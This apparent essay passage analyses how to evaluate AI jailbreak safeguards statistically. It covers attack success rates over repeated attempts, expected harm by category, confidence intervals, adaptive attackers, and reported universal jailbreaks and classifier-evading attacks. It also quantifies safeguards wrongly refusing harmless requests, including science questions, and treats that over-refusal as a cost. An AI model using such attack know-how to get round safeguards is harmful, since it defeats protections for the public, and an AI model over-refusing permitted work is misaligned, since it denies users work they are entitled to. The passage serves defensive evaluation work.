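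A report should give the number of attempts alongside the relative reduction, because the safeguard's benefit depends on both. If tries were independent, a safeguard that lowered the success rate per try from 40% to 4% would make almost no difference after 200 tries, because nearly every attack would succeed either way. The same tenfold reduction from 1% to 0.1% would still help, lowering the chance of success within 200 tries from 87% to 18%.

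In a summary of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret these rates. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the risk is far lower.

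Anthropic also reports severity in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, writing that it found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". paddo (2026) adds in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in the card's own attack tests ran on the weaker fallback model that takes over when a safeguard is triggered. Breaking that model may give an attacker less than breaking the main model would.

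Release depends on these results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology are what allow the company to offer it to all users.

### From a success rate to expected harm

A rate becomes useful for this decision once the developer multiplies it by the number of attempts and by the harm that a success does:

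expected harm = Σ over categories (attempts × success rate × severity)

The next table applies this to an invented month with 10,000 attempts. The same safeguard prevents 90% of successes in every category, and one fraud has a severity of 1.

| Category | Attempts | ASR without safeguard | ASR with safeguard | Successes remaining | Severity | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9,000 | 40% | 4% | 360 | 1 | 360 |
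| Hacking | 900 | 10% | 1% | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Weapons | 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Weapons account for almost two-thirds of the remaining harm, even though the developer expects only one success every ten months. The success rate for weapons is also the one that a test measures least precisely. If the 0.1% came from one success in 1,000 independent attempts, the Wilson interval would extend to 0.56%, and the harm from weapons could be about 5,600 instead of 1,000.

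A safeguard may also change how severe a successful attack is. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise the conversation from classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way receives worse answers, so counting successes understates the protection. The researchers warn, however, that attackers can probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

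Some harms also require many successes. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a scientific process with 50 steps, all of which an attacker must complete. They assume the attacker has a 95% chance of completing each step with fully detailed answers and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on their most successful red teamer, they suppose that the classifiers let an attacker get full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest.

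The average chance per step is then 77%. If steps are independent, the chance of completing all 50 falls from 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰), a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and put the factor at about 100,000.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that an attack gives full detail on every step 60% of the time and half the detail on every step otherwise. The chance of finishing is then 0.6 × 7.7%, or 4.6%, so the classifiers reduce it by only 40%. Sharma and colleagues present their model as an illustration and acknowledge that real steps depend on one another. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, because such attacks would help at every step.

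### Attackers who adapt

The calculation so far treats the success rate as fixed, but attackers can change their methods in response to a safeguard. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks, "in over 99% of cases", the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. An attacker who knows that this technique rarely works will try another, which the 99% figure doesn't cover.

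No one in the reward programme for the two-stage classifiers found an attack that answered all eight questions in detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The rate of 8.8 breaks per million queries therefore reflects who took part in the programme and what they were willing to do for the money on offer.

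A developer can allow for this by calculating expected harm twice, once with the rate for known attacks and once with the rate that the best available attackers achieve after studying the safeguard.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Attacks are rare among ordinary conversations, so a small false-positive rate can affect far more people than the safeguard stops. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. A million conversations then contain 100 attacks, and a false-positive rate of 0.38% adds about 3,800 refusals of harmless requests. The number of such refusals for each success averted is

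(harmless conversations × added refusal rate) / (attacks × fall in success rate)

The next table assumes that the safeguard prevents 95% of successes.

| ASR without safeguard | Successes averted per million conversations | Harmless refusals per success averted, at 0.38% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 82 | 47 | 6 |
| 14% | 13 | 286 | 38 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 4,000 | 530 |

The number of harmless requests a safeguard refuses for each successful attack it prevents depends on the absolute fall in the success rate, so the same relative reduction can involve few or many such refusals. Refusing 4,000 harmless requests might be worthwhile to prevent one successful attack involving a weapon, but not one involving a minor fraud.

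The production classifiers' false-positive rate is probably below the reported 0.05%. Anthropic describes that figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month of real traffic, so it would also count any genuine attacks that were flagged.

An average score also doesn't show which users a safeguard affects most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports tests of Claude Fable 5 by the company Vals AI. When an older model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the overall score was 75.14%. Counting those refusals as failures lowered it to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, the same change lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. Most users would hardly notice this safeguard, but a chemist or biologist might find the model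 unusable for some work.

Safeguards can also lower performance on unrelated tasks. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, on a test of computer tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In the system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses.

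Developers can also loosen a safeguard. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology that could serve harmful purposes. Like the 95%, this relative figure omits the starting rate. An 85% cut unblocks 8,500 conversations in a million if the safeguard previously blocked 1% of them, but only 85 if it blocked 0.01%.

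### Comparing the upper end with a threshold

Once a developer knows how much harm it will accept, it can work backwards to the highest acceptable attack success rate. Setting this threshold before the test prevents the developer from adjusting it to fit the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises this problem with the biology evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below the company's next risk level, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Those evaluations measured ability, but the same question applies to attack success rates.

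Sharma and colleagues set limits on the classifier's drawbacks, such as at most 0.5 percentage points of added refusals on one collection of long chats. They then chose the classifier settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. This procedure does not set a maximum attack success rate.

Suppose a developer decided in advance to deploy only if fewer than 5% of such attacks succeed. The observed 4.4% is below that threshold, but the true rate could be above it. A developer who looked only at the estimate would approve a system with a true rate of exactly 5% about half the time. Requiring the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 5% should reduce this to about 2.5% of the time, if the interval is accurate.

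Sharma and colleagues calculated their intervals with the ordinary formula, which treats the 5,681 attempts as independent. But the attempts came from ten requests, with about 568 attempts per request. The next table shows how clustering by request would change the interval, and how often a system with a true rate of 5% would pass if the developer still used the ordinary interval.

| ICC within requests | Design effect | Interval for the 4.4% | Chance that a 5% system passes |
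|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.9% to 4.9% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 3.0% to 5.8% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 29 | 1.5% to 7.3% | 37% |

The system passes if judged by the ordinary interval, which ends just below 5%. But with an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.01, the correct interval extends to 5.8%, and the system fails.

An ICC of 0.01 is a modest assumption, since it means that the success rates of the ten requests have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. In the human red-teaming exercise, more than 30 reported attacks succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest. A sevenfold range in success rates around an average of 4.4% would give about that standard deviation. The table also ignores the techniques that attempts share, and having only ten clusters calls for a multiplier larger than 1.96.

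The ordinary interval would be closer to correct if these ten requests were the only ones that mattered. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that malicious actors would need answered, which suggests that the ten stand for a longer list. A developer in this position should write new requests rather than more variants of the same ten.

### What a developer can't know before release

A developer can't know in advance how many attacks a model will face, but it can calculate the number of attempts at which its decision would change. If it could tolerate 100 successes a year, it would reach that limit after about 2,300 attempts at a rate of 4.4%, or 1,400 at the upper rate of 7.3%. A rough forecast is enough if the developer expects a few hundred attempts or tens of thousands, since both are far from these thresholds. Records from earlier models can help with the forecast, as can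 a trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues ran, in which classifiers score real traffic before they start blocking it.

The success rate in a test may also differ greatly from the rate in use. The unprotected model's rate was 86% on one set of attacks and 14% on the other, and real attackers may do better or worse than either. Multiplying a test rate by the expected number of attempts can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of successful attacks, even if the interval is correct.

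As with the DeepSeek ratio, the relative reduction may carry over to real attacks better than the difference does. If a developer's records suggest that 2% of real attacks succeed without the classifiers, a 95% reduction would lower that rate to a plausible 0.1%. The reductions were similar on the two sets of attacks, 95% and 96%, which offers some support for this, although the classifiers differed and two sets are very few.

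The reduction may be smaller for attackers who adapt or keep trying. If it were only 50% for them, their success rate would be 1%, and 10,000 attempts would produce 100 successes instead of 10. A developer that can't rule out 100 successes should check whether it would still release the model in that case.
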